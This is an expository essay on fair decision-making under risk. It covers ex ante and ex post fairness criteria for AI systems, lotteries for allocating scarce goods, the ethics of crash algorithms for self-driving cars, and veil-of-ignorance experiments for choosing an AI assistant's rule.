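In the three-action example, no single action gives both groups more than 4, but a mixture gives each an expected 5. The average criterion favors mixing for the same reason that an ex ante planner tosses a coin for the kidney. The criterion also makes training harder, because standard methods rate an action by the rewards that follow it, while here the value of A depends on how often the system picks C. Picking A more often helps a great deal if the system nearly always picks C, but does harm if it already picks A nearly always, so the developer has to adjust all the probabilities together.

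Once training has fixed these probabilities, the system follows them. If a system recalculated the average criterion partway through a run, the argument Benjamin made to his mother could apply, and the system could toss again.

The per-run criterion needs no coin flip in this example, but it can require a record of who has already gained. Suppose group 1 received 2 units before the system chose among A, B and C. The two groups' totals would then be 11 and 1 under A, 6 and 4 under B, and 3 and 9 under C, with products of 11, 24 and 27. The best action is now C, although the options are the same as before. Fan and colleagues compare this to an assistant that buys dessert for a household. Which person's favourite it should buy this week depends on whose it bought last week.

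They also show how much forgetting can lower the expected geometric mean of users' rewards. One of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the system then gives 1 to everyone except one user of its choice. If it remembers who was lucky, it can leave out that user, and everyone ends with 1. If it doesn't remember, it leaves out the right user only one time in n. The rest of the time, someone ends with nothing, which makes the geometric mean zero. With ten users, forgetting lowers the expected geometric mean from 1 to 0.1.

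Memory also makes learning from records harder, because the records must cover different histories as well as different situations. In a small grid world with 30 recorded runs, Kim and colleagues found that the data covered only 24–32% of the possible combinations of position, time and past rewards. Past rewards don't affect how the system moves, so the researchers could copy each record and attach other histories to it. This raised coverage to 69–79% and, on average, closed about a further 9% of the gap between the recorded behaviour and the best possible policy.

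Another limit is computational, so more data can't remove it. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected geometric mean, even when nothing in the environment is random. In their proof, items arrive one at a time, and the system must give each item to a single user. Finding the best policy then means finding the best way to allocate indivisible items, which is a hard problem. Under the average criterion, the system can in effect split an item by giving several users a chance of getting it, and an efficient solution exists.

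### Does repetition justify the average?

A common rule of thumb is to use the average criterion when a policy will run many times and the per-run criterion when it will run once. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give an example of each case in *It's a matter of timescale*. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about average speed and power use, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how that one treatment turns out.

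The rule works well for A, B and C if the same two groups face the choice 100 times and their returns add up. Always choosing B gives each group 400. Tossing a coin every time gives each an expected 500, and both groups have about a 99% chance of ending with at least 400. Alternating between A and C gives each exactly 500.

But the per-run criterion also favours alternating if we count all 100 rounds as one long run, since 500 × 500 is more than 400 × 400. Repetition shows that a single round was too short to judge fairness by, much as a single gamble was for Ann and Bob, but it doesn't show that the developer should care about averages for their own sake.

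The argument fails if the people change, so how often the same person is affected matters more than the number of runs. If every round serves two new groups, 100 coin tosses leave 100 groups with 9 and another 100 with 1, and no group gets the average of 5. This can be easy to miss when a label such as "group 1" stays the same, because the passengers waiting in the north of a city on Tuesday may not be those who had good service on Monday.

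It also fails if gains and losses don't add up over time. Someone who misses a dialysis appointment because no taxi came isn't compensated by two taxis the next day. Mertens and colleagues make this point with toxic substances, which can do harm through one large dose, a month's total or years of exposure. An employer who schedules the work needs to monitor all three, so neither criterion is enough alone.

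The experiment is less convincing than the argument. In it, three workers with different skill levels share three tasks of different toxicity over 30-day months, and a worker's score drops steeply once their monthly toxic dose passes about 400. The policy trained on the per-run criterion rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The policy trained on the average criterion protected two workers and "sacrificed" the least experienced.

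The S-shaped score would favour the sacrifice under either criterion, so this result doesn't show that the average criterion is dangerous. Once a worker is far above 400, further exposure barely lowers the score. Leaving chance variation aside, if the least experienced worker does the worst task all month, the other two can have doses of about 190 and 120. That scores about 1.98 out of 3, while three workers at 400 score 1.5. The rotation was therefore not the best policy even by the per-run criterion. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, which may explain the contrast.

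For some one-off decisions, the choice of criterion makes no difference. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) plan transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam and test whether different groups' expected returns are fair. Their test compares the worst-off group's return under each plan, then the combined return of the two worst-off groups, and so on, so returns of 5 and 3 count as fairer than 8 and 0. A city builds a line only once, so under the rule of thumb the per-run criterion would apply. But the paper considers only policies that don't randomise, so if a plan's effects are also predictable, each group gets exactly its expected return.

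### Fair before the draw, nearly fair after it

When items can't be split, a system can still try to be fair both before and after a lottery assigns them. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) look for lotteries that are exactly fair beforehand and approximately fair whatever the outcome. They define fairness as *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody would prefer someone else's share.

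Suppose Ann and Bob are to share a radio and a bicycle. The radio is worth 1 to each of them, and the bicycle is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. A coin toss decides who gets the bicycle, and the other gets the radio. Before the toss both have the same chances, so neither envies the other. Afterwards the person with the radio envies the person with the bicycle, but wouldn't if the bicycle were removed. This is called *envy-freeness up to one good*, because removing a single item from the other person's share would end the envy. Tossing a coin for both items together would be just as fair beforehand, but it fails this test because the loser gets nothing and would still envy the winner's radio if the bicycle were removed.

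With more people and items, an obvious method is to let people take turns choosing, in a random order. Any order leaves people envy-free up to one good, but before the order is drawn, someone may still prefer another person's chances to their own. In one version of an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people share three items, which the first person values at 1.1, 1 and 0.6. If the group repeats the division six times, using each possible order once, she collects 5.5 in total but values what the second person collected at 5.6, so repeating this cycle would not remove her envy.

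Their own method sets the chances first, then uses them to allocate the actual shares. Everyone notionally eats their favourite remaining item at the same speed, moving on to the next when it runs out. After one unit of time, the portion of each item a person has eaten becomes their probability of getting it, and a draw gives each person one whole item. The process then repeats with whatever is left. Ann and Bob each eat half of the bicycle and then half of the radio, which leads to the coin toss above.

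Nobody envies anyone's chances, because each person always ate what they liked best among the items left. The result is also nearly fair after the draw. What a person gets in one round is worth at least as much to them as anything left for later rounds, so they can only envy another person's first item. In follow-up work, the computer scientist Haris Aziz showed that the older version of this procedure, in which everyone eats until nothing is left, can also produce a lottery in which every result is envy-free up to one good.

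Both methods need only each person's ranking of the items, so they suit a system that has learned what people prefer but not by how much. However, they can waste value. Suppose Ann gets the radio for certain and Bob has a 75% chance of the bicycle, which otherwise goes to Ann. Ann expects 1.5, as she did with the coin toss, while Bob expects 2.25 instead of 2. Neither envies the other beforehand, but one time in four Ann gets both items and Bob gets nothing.

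Freeman and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable, using what is in effect the same radio and bicycle example. If every result must be envy-free up to one good, each person gets one item. If every result must also be efficient, meaning that not even a lottery over the items could improve on it, Bob must always get the bicycle. Ann then gets the radio, which is worth 1 to her, less than half of the 3 that both items are worth to her. A well-known rule that maximises the product of utilities also gives Bob the bicycle every time, because 1 × 3 is more than 2 × 1.

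The guarantee after the draw is also weak when there is little to share. With one kidney and two patients, giving it to Ann without a draw leaves Bob envy-free up to one good, because without the kidney she has nothing for him to envy. Only the condition on chances requires a coin toss. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) lists later results with stronger guarantees after the draw, but these can require a weaker guarantee before it. In one case, the lottery ensures only that people value their own prospects at least half as highly as anyone else's.

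### Drawing lots instead of taking the top scores

Hospitals and employers often use a model to score people and then take those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that many of them should draw lots instead. They start from Broome's (1990) account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason to give it to them, and that claim doesn't disappear because someone else's is slightly stronger. If one kidney patient has a 51% chance of survival and another 49%, always choosing the first gives the second nothing for a claim that is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction".

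Weighted lotteries look much worse when one person's claim is far stronger than another's. If two patients' chances of survival are 99% and 1%, the patient with the 1% chance will occasionally win, and the philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this would be very unfair to the other. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. For example, a programme with 100 places could give 50 to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots for the other 50 among the next 100 people.

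Lotteries also help when many organisations use the same model. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all five use the same ranking, they reject the same 75% of applicants, but if each draws lots independently, with equal chances for everyone, only about 24% get no interview. Jain and colleagues simulated weighted lotteries and found that, with more than two decision makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% could reduce the share of people whom everyone rejects by more than 20%.

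This measure is ex post because it counts the people who end up with nothing. The lottery reduces that number because the same applicants go through several draws, so someone who loses one can still get an interview through another. With a single kidney there is only one draw, so the only case for a lottery is based on the patients' claims to the kidney.

When predictions are poor, using a lottery can reduce accuracy only slightly. The researchers used Swiss data from 2003 to choose unemployed people for job support, aiming to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and a partial lottery for half of the places lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points. They also trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom every version placed in the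 top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery with chances proportional to the number of versions that selected them. With one type of model, this lottery filled 32% of places and reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues treat uncertainty about people's claims as a second reason for drawing lots, since a decision maker with a fixed ranking has to follow it even where it is wrong. That argument seems too strong for a single decision. If the model's best guess slightly favours one patient, uncertainty means that little is lost on average by drawing lots, but it doesn't make a lottery better than following the guess. Uncertainty becomes a reason in its own right when several organisations would otherwise repeat the same mistake about the same person. Jain and colleagues don't extend their proposal to criminal trials, where each defendant's case should be decided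 on its own merits and not by comparison with others.

### When the values are uncertain too

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows which W to use. A system might instead be unsure whether, say, a plain sum or a sum of logs is right. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that the order of operations matters here too. The usual proposal is to score each option by every moral theory one finds credible and average the scores, weighted by how likely each theory is to be correct. This handles uncertainty about facts first, within each theory, and then averages over theories, but other orders are possible.

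Suppose a town is choosing between a dam and a well, and two theories are equally likely to be correct. The dam's effects are certain, but they are worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The well has an even chance of reaching water, which is worth 4 on both theories, while a dry hole is worth 0. Risk lowers an option's value on both theories, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1 instead of 2.

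| Method | Dam | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: score the option by each theory, then average | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post: score each final outcome by each theory, then average | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante: merge both uncertainties into one gamble, score it by each theory, then average | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse: for each outcome, treat the doubt about theories as a gamble and score it, then average | 1 | 2 |

Each project has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0. The standard method still scores the dam twice as high, because it penalises the risk of a dry hole but not the risk of having the wrong values. If risking a worthless result is bad on both theories, it is hard to see why the source of the risk should matter, though one can reply that risk aversion concerns what may happen in the world, and the dam's effects are not in doubt. The ex ante method treats both sources alike and keeps the theories' risk aversion,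 while the ex post method ignores it. Dietrich and Jabarian don't choose between the methods here. They admit that all four also rely on a strong assumption, that a value of 4 means the same on both theories.

They prove that the methods agree on every option only if one is certain that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes. If one has any doubt about this, the order matters. The result resembles Adler and Sanchirico's result about weighted sums.

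Their ex ante and reverse methods also assume that, on any one theory, two options are equally good if they offer the same chances of the same values. The average criterion breaks this assumption. Action A is worth log 9, and so is either result of the toss between A and C, yet the toss itself is worth log 25. These two methods therefore give no definite answer when a developer is unsure whether a system should be fair on average or in every run. The standard method does give one. With equal confidence in both criteria, the toss scores the average of log 25 and log 9, which is log 15, just below log 16 for action B. The developer would need to be more than about 56% confident in the average criterion for the toss to score higher than B.

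## Programming self-driving cars for unavoidable crashes

Even very safe self-driving cars will sometimes be unable to avoid hitting someone. A delivery system can make up for a bad run on the next one, but no later trip can compensate someone who dies in a crash. A human driver about to crash has almost no time to think, but a programmer can decide what the car will do years earlier, when nobody knows who will be in the car or in its way.

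The philosopher Patrick Lin points out that even a large gain in safety changes who dies. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reply, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, that a safety measure is in a person's interest if it improves their chances at the time of the decision, whatever happens later. Someone who advises a friend to fly from Egypt to South Africa, because flying is safer than going by boat, has given good advice even if the plane crashes. A glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay rescuers long enough for a driver to bleed to death, but having one was still in that driver's interest.

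They add that the argument works only if the cars don't raise the risk to any identifiable group. In their view, a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights for the benefit of others, however large the benefit.

This argument supports allowing self-driving cars but leaves open how they should crash. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller extended the reasoning to crash programs in 2017. Hübner and White (2018) explain in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that Gogoll and Müller's argument appeals only to self-interest. People can't tell which position they will occupy in a future crash, so they should treat every position as equally likely and choose the program that gives them the best chance of escaping harm, which is the one that minimises harm overall. The argument rests on *hypothetical consent*, meaning that everyone would have reason to agree to the program even though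 nobody has actually done so.

### A hundred crashes a year

To see how this works, take a city with invented numbers. It has a million inhabitants, who all walk equally often, and 200,000 of them never ride in cars. Each year its self-driving cars get into 100 crashes in which somebody must die and braking comes too late to help:

- In 60 of them, three pedestrians are in the road ahead of a car with one occupant. The car can hit them or swerve into a wall, which kills the occupant.
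- In the other 40, a fallen load blocks the road ahead of a car with three occupants. The car can hit the load, which kills all three, or swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian.

The last two columns give each person's risk, in deaths per 100,000 people a year.

| Program | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Risk for car users | Risk for people who never ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
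| Protect occupants | 0 | 220 | 22 | 22 |
| Stay in lane | 120 | 180 | 33 | 18 |
| Minimise deaths | 60 | 40 | 11.5 | 4 |
| Minimise deaths, but never drive onto the pavement | 180 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |

Car users are also pedestrians, so even they are about twice as safe with cars that minimise deaths as with cars that protect occupants. People who never ride in cars benefit even more. If the city voted before the year began, both groups would have reason to prefer cars that minimise deaths.

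Suppose a woman is riding to work alone, and her car steers into a wall to spare three pedestrians. Her family can say that she would be alive if the car had protected her, and that she never agreed to die for strangers. The ex ante reply is that the program had roughly halved her risk. That is true, but the comparison with windscreens is imperfect, because windscreens aren't designed to delay rescuers, whereas her car was programmed to hit the wall. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, counts the danger of using victims as mere instruments among the central problems for such programs. Strictly speaking, the car didn't use her that way, since the pedestrians would have been just as safe if she had survived the impact.

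Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, has a different objection to arguments from self-interest. After a crash, people will want to know whether a moral principle directly justifies what the car did, and an appeal to everyone's earlier self-interest doesn't give them such a principle. Someone could answer that three deaths are worse than one, but that is a reason for the program whether or not it was in the woman's interest.

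### Justifying a rule to each person

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, *contractualism* holds that an act is permissible if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a thousand headaches can't outweigh one death. When a policy is risky, they have to decide what counts as a person's objection. *Ex ante contractualism* bases objections on the prospects the policy gives each person. *Ex post contractualism* bases them on what will actually happen to people, including whoever fares worst, even if nobody yet knows who that is.

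Frick (2015) defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, a disease will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine fails. If every child gets the second vaccine, about 1,000 will die. Still, a parent might reasonably choose it for an only child, and every other parent could reason the same way, so it is permissible on the ex ante view. On the ex post view it is impermissible, because a child who dies has a much stronger objection than a child with a limp.

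Like the second vaccine, many ordinary activities, such as flying, building and driving, bring modest benefits to many people and kill a few. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which truly avoid adding up harms work only in a handful of odd cases, and that they would rule out all action if extended to everyday conduct that puts others at risk.

The ex ante version avoids this result but makes permissibility depend heavily on what people know. It treats *identified victims*, particular people known to face a harm, differently from *statistical victims*, people a policy will harm but whom no one can identify in advance. Suppose a genetic test revealed which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail. Those children would then have an overwhelming objection to the vaccine, making it impermissible, even though the number of deaths would be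 the same.

Similarly, a town might have to choose between rescuing one trapped miner and removing a 1-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. Removing the risk would save ten lives on average, but no single person's objection to such a small risk is as strong as the miner's objection to being left to die. Frick accepts that identified lives have some priority in principle. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that Frick's case for this is unsound and recommends an amended ex post view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also objects that the ex ante view gives weight to irrelevant information about who people are. He proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under.

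In the invented city, the ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism can both support programming cars to minimise deaths. The woman who hit the wall has an ex post objection to this program, but each of the three pedestrians would have had an equally strong objection to a car that protected her. Since each objection concerns the loss of one life, a contractualist can let the two extra lives break the tie. The full-information argument supports the same program, because a planner who knew every victim's name would still prefer 100 deaths to 220. The two versions differ more on questions such as speed limits, where one person's death has to be weighed against slightly longer journeys for everyone else.

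A harder problem for the ex ante view is deciding which moment counts as "before." Hübner and White compare Gogoll and Müller's argument to John Harris's *survival lottery*, a thought experiment from 1975. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for their organs. Everyone's chances of survival go up, so everyone seems to have reason to accept the scheme.

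Frick responds to schemes of this kind by dividing them into steps and requiring each step to be justifiable to everyone at the time it is taken. Once the computer has picked someone, the doctors could not justify killing a particular person who would otherwise live. But the same test causes trouble for the crash program, because when a car's sensors detect a fallen load ahead and a pedestrian on the pavement, she is as much a particular person as the loser of the lottery. She is a statistical victim if what matters is the moment when the manufacturer installs the program, but an identified one if it is the moment when the car swerves.

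A defender can say that nobody makes a decision at the later moment, because the car is only carrying out an earlier one. This doesn't seem enough, because a hospital could let a machine carry out the whole survival lottery, and the lottery would be no more acceptable. If the two cases differ, it must be for some other reason, such as the pedestrian's right to be left out of other people's emergencies.

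### Whose risk goes up?

In the table, both groups are better off if cars minimise deaths than if they protect occupants, but only because car users also walk. Someone who always rides and never walks would face no risk from these crashes if cars protected occupants, and a risk of 7.5 per 100,000 if cars minimised deaths. Someone who sells newspapers on the pavement, and never rides or crosses the road, would face no risk from them if cars stayed in lane, but some risk if cars minimised deaths. So whether a program raises anyone's risk depends on what we compare it with.

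If we compare the four programs with today's human drivers, and self-driving cars crash much less often, all four might lower everyone's risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition would then support introducing the cars but wouldn't help us choose between the programs.

Berkey discusses a version of this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. Self-driving cars will share the road with ordinary ones for many years, and the first people to own them will probably be rich. If the cars are programmed to put their occupants first, they will shift risk onto people who can't afford a self-driving car. In one of his examples, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has strayed into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus has a 90% chance of going over the edge, which means about 28 expected deaths. If the car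 drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus is almost certainly safe.

Poorer drivers might still be safer than they are now, even if cars favoured their occupants. Berkey agrees that this would be better than having no self-driving cars, but he doubts that those are the only options, because buyers who understood how safe the cars were might accept a fairer program. He thinks minimising total harm will usually spread risk evenly, because people can't predict where they will be in a crash. The exception is someone who always drives along a certain road in one direction, if the program tends to sacrifice people travelling that way. In such cases he would generally still minimise harm, even though not everyone could expect to benefit. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would see a serious ethical problem there.

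A program that minimised expected harm might also disadvantage careful people. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet, hitting the helmeted rider will probably do less harm. Such a program would therefore make helmets less worth wearing, and riders who wore them anyway could reasonably complain both before and after a crash.

Counting total deaths cannot reveal these effects. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, warns in *Enter Technico* that fewer accidents overall could hide a shift of harm from occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. Children are also harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. According to ETSC's *Ethics of automated vehicles*, an expert group advising the European Commission asked whether the new vehicles would put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk and called for an objective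 baseline of road safety.

If some people's risks do go up, those who benefit could compensate them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people can justify to one another routine activities that are useful but dangerous. Unlike Frick's vaccines, these activities can't be broken down into separate gambles with the same risk for everyone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of self-driving cars should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims afterwards for a risk that others found worth taking, though it would do little for those who are killed.

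### Bystanders and people who cause the danger

Hübner and White object to the survival lottery because it treats everyone's life as available for saving other lives. They accept minimising harm among people already *involved* in a crash, but would not let a car bring anyone *uninvolved* into it, such as a customer in a roadside café. They say an argument from self-interest can't justify this exception, because anyone might turn out to be the customer.

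Hübner and White offer two definitions of who counts as uninvolved. Under the first, people are uninvolved if they would be unharmed if the car did nothing. They therefore have a right not to be harmed, which outweighs others' right to be rescued. Under the second, people are uninvolved if they have not accepted the dangers of traffic and can expect to be safe where they are. A driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition, because they would be unharmed if the car stayed in its lane, but involved under the second, because they chose to be on the road. Hübner and White do not choose between the definitions.

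The last row of the table shows the results of their rule for pavements. Under it, 180 people die instead of 100, all of them car occupants. People who never ride would prefer the rule, since their risk falls from 4 to 0, but car users' risk would nearly double. A defender of the rule must therefore say that people may not make themselves safer by endangering those who stay out of traffic, even when doing so would reduce total deaths.

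Kauppinen makes a similar argument in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, but focuses on who created the danger. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party leap over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by hitting a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not swerve, although three may die instead of one. In a second case, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners onto a road open to traffic. Because the runners had no way of knowing about the danger, he thinks the driver should minimise harm.

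Kauppinen claims that the students are *liable*, not that they deserve to die. He means that making them bear a risk they could easily have avoided creating would not wrong them. He applies the same idea to people who use self-driving cars. They know that a car may endanger others, so by default it should direct more of the risk towards its user than towards, say, a sunbather in a park. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to blaming a user whose car happens to crash when every other user took the same risk. Kauppinen replies that liability doesn't require blame.

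Because a careful user is only slightly liable, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user and a one-in-five chance of endangering the sunbather. This resembles a weighted lottery among people with unequal claims to a scarce good. Human drivers couldn't choose this way, but a programmer could easily make a car do so. But no car can yet tell a reckless student from a lost runner in the second before impact. Kauppinen concludes that self-driving cars might reduce the number of deaths and still kill more of the wrong people. He counts this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to limit their use where there are many pedestrians.

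### Approving of a car and buying it

In surveys published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to reduce casualties. But most also said they would not buy one, and they objected to a law requiring such cars. The researchers warned that a law of this kind might put people off self-driving cars, and that slower adoption could cause more deaths than the required programming would prevent.

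These attitudes make sense for someone who simply wants to stay alive, though Nyholm calls them inconsistent or paradoxical. If every car in the invented city minimises deaths, a car user's risk is 11.5. If she alone switches to a car that protects its occupants, her risk falls to 4, because she is then in danger only when she walks. If everyone switches, her risk rises to 22. Gogoll and Müller see this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by being selfish but all do worse when everyone is. They conclude that the law should impose one program on all cars.

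Buying a car also removes some of the uncertainty about where a person will be in a crash. A voter doesn't know this, but a buyer knows she will usually be inside her own car when it crashes. A system that learned from people's votes would learn to minimise deaths, while one that learned from their purchases would learn to protect occupants.

People's answers also depend on the options they are given. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories, but it made people choose whom to save. In a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, participants could also ask for equal treatment, and the share who favoured people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Sources disagree about whether most participants still preferred to save more lives. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still wanted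 to save the larger group and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer says the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse. If Hölzer is right, much of the apparent support for minimising deaths may come from forcing people to choose.

### The German rules and the case for braking

In June 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. They give human life priority over property and forbid cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of people hurt.

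Those last two provisions seem to conflict, and the commission used the ex ante argument to reconcile them. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was also in the interest of its eventual victims before anyone could identify them. The commission added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Together these rules nearly match the last row of the table.

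Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving followed in 2021. According to Hölzer, it requires accident-avoidance systems to be designed to prevent and reduce harm, put human life first, and not weigh lives by personal characteristics. These requirements don't specify whether three lives count for more than one, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

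Criminal law is stricter about individual drivers. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023), the driver of a full school bus is not justified in deliberately running over a pedestrian on the pavement to save everyone on board. The law may still excuse the driver, who would otherwise die. That excuse is much harder to extend to a programmer who writes the same manoeuvre into a car, because the programmer is not in danger.

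United Nations Regulation 157 already limits swerving by cars that keep themselves in lane while a person stands ready to take over. Such a car may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users. The swerve also must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

In his December 2025 review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book, Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in all crash scenarios. Cars can't always count the people ahead of them, and they can't predict how others will react to a swerve. A car that leaves the road may also roll over or hit someone its sensors missed.

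Staying in lane is the deadliest program in the invented city, with 300 deaths, but only because I assumed that braking never helps and that every swerve works as intended.

In a real crash, braking would slow the car before it hit the fallen load. If that reduced each of the three occupants' chance of dying to below one in three, hitting the load would cause less than one expected death. Swerving and killing the pedestrian would then be the worse choice, even for someone who only counts deaths.

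## Choosing an AI assistant's rule before knowing whom it will help

Someone voting on how self-driving cars should behave in a crash can't tell where she will be in the next accident, but she knows how often she drives and how often she walks. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on the principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing even that much about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about economics, psychology and other sciences, but nothing about their own characteristics, their idea of a good life or their social and historical circumstances. This prevents them from choosing principles for their own advantage.

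John Harsanyi had already drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar idea. Researchers have since used the veil of ignorance to choose a rule for an AI assistant.

### One veil, two rules

Suppose four people each have a field of trees to harvest, and an assistant has time to help two of them. It collects more in the dense fields. The harvests in the table are invented.

| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Average |
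|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Help the worst-off | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Maximise the total | 10 | 20 | 80 | 110 | 55 |

Harsanyi's chooser assumes that she is equally likely to have any of the fields, and she maximises her expected utility. If each tree counts as one unit of utility, she expects 55 from the maximising rule and 50 from the other, so she chooses the maximising rule. Her expected utility is always the average of everyone's utilities, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. This argument is separate from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, in which people know who they are.

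Rawls gave the people behind his veil no probabilities. He thought they would follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. They would compare the worst outcomes, 30 and 10, and help the worst-off.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, maximin would require choosing a rule that raises the lowest harvest from 10 to 11 over one that leaves it at 10 but adds 1,000 to each of the others. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks the two men disagree primarily about morality, not about technical points of decision theory. On his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality.

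It is also hard to tell from a single choice which of them someone agrees with. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of trees they get. Average utility is then 6.95 when the assistant helps the worst-off and 6.77 when it maximises the total number of trees. Harsanyi's chooser, who wants the highest average utility, would therefore also have the assistant help the worst-off.

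### The harvesting game

In five online studies, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked 2,508 people in the United Kingdom to choose a rule for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four whose fields had different numbers of trees. The other three members were computer players, though in four of the studies participants thought they were people. The assistant could either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. The researchers promised a bonus for each tree in the participant's own field, but they paid everyone the maximum.

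Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off rather than maximise. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the share at almost 75%. The summary is inconsistent about participants who knew their field. It gives the share who helped the worst-off as almost 25%, but also as about half the share behind the veil, which would be closer to 37%. On either figure, most of them maximised.

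These percentages may make the effect look larger than it usually was. The paper reports odds ratios, and the ratio between a share of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) and a share of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) is 9. Weidinger and colleagues found a ratio of 9.3 in their first study, which had 239 participants, but only 2.6 and 2.2 in two later studies with about 890 participants each. If 75% helped the worst-off behind the veil, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 54% did so without it. This conversion is rough because the analysis also accounted for people's positions.

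The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect on their choices. Gabriel and McKee nevertheless describe the pattern as consistent across all five studies. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason well about principles. The word "disadvantaged" may instead have pushed participants in the earlier studies towards one answer. With 235 participants, the fifth study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

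### Risk, politics and fairness

In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". Participants who knew their field talked more about their own benefit. Choices behind the veil could also reflect caution, since someone who might get the worst field may want insurance against it, whatever she thinks about fairness. But participants' attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation. Where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative accounted for 2.5%, and between left and right for 1%.

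The gap between 6.5% and 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured attitudes to risk with a general question but took the mentions of fairness from people's explanations of the choice they had just made. Someone who has helped the worst-off, for any reason, will find it easy to write "fairness" as the explanation.

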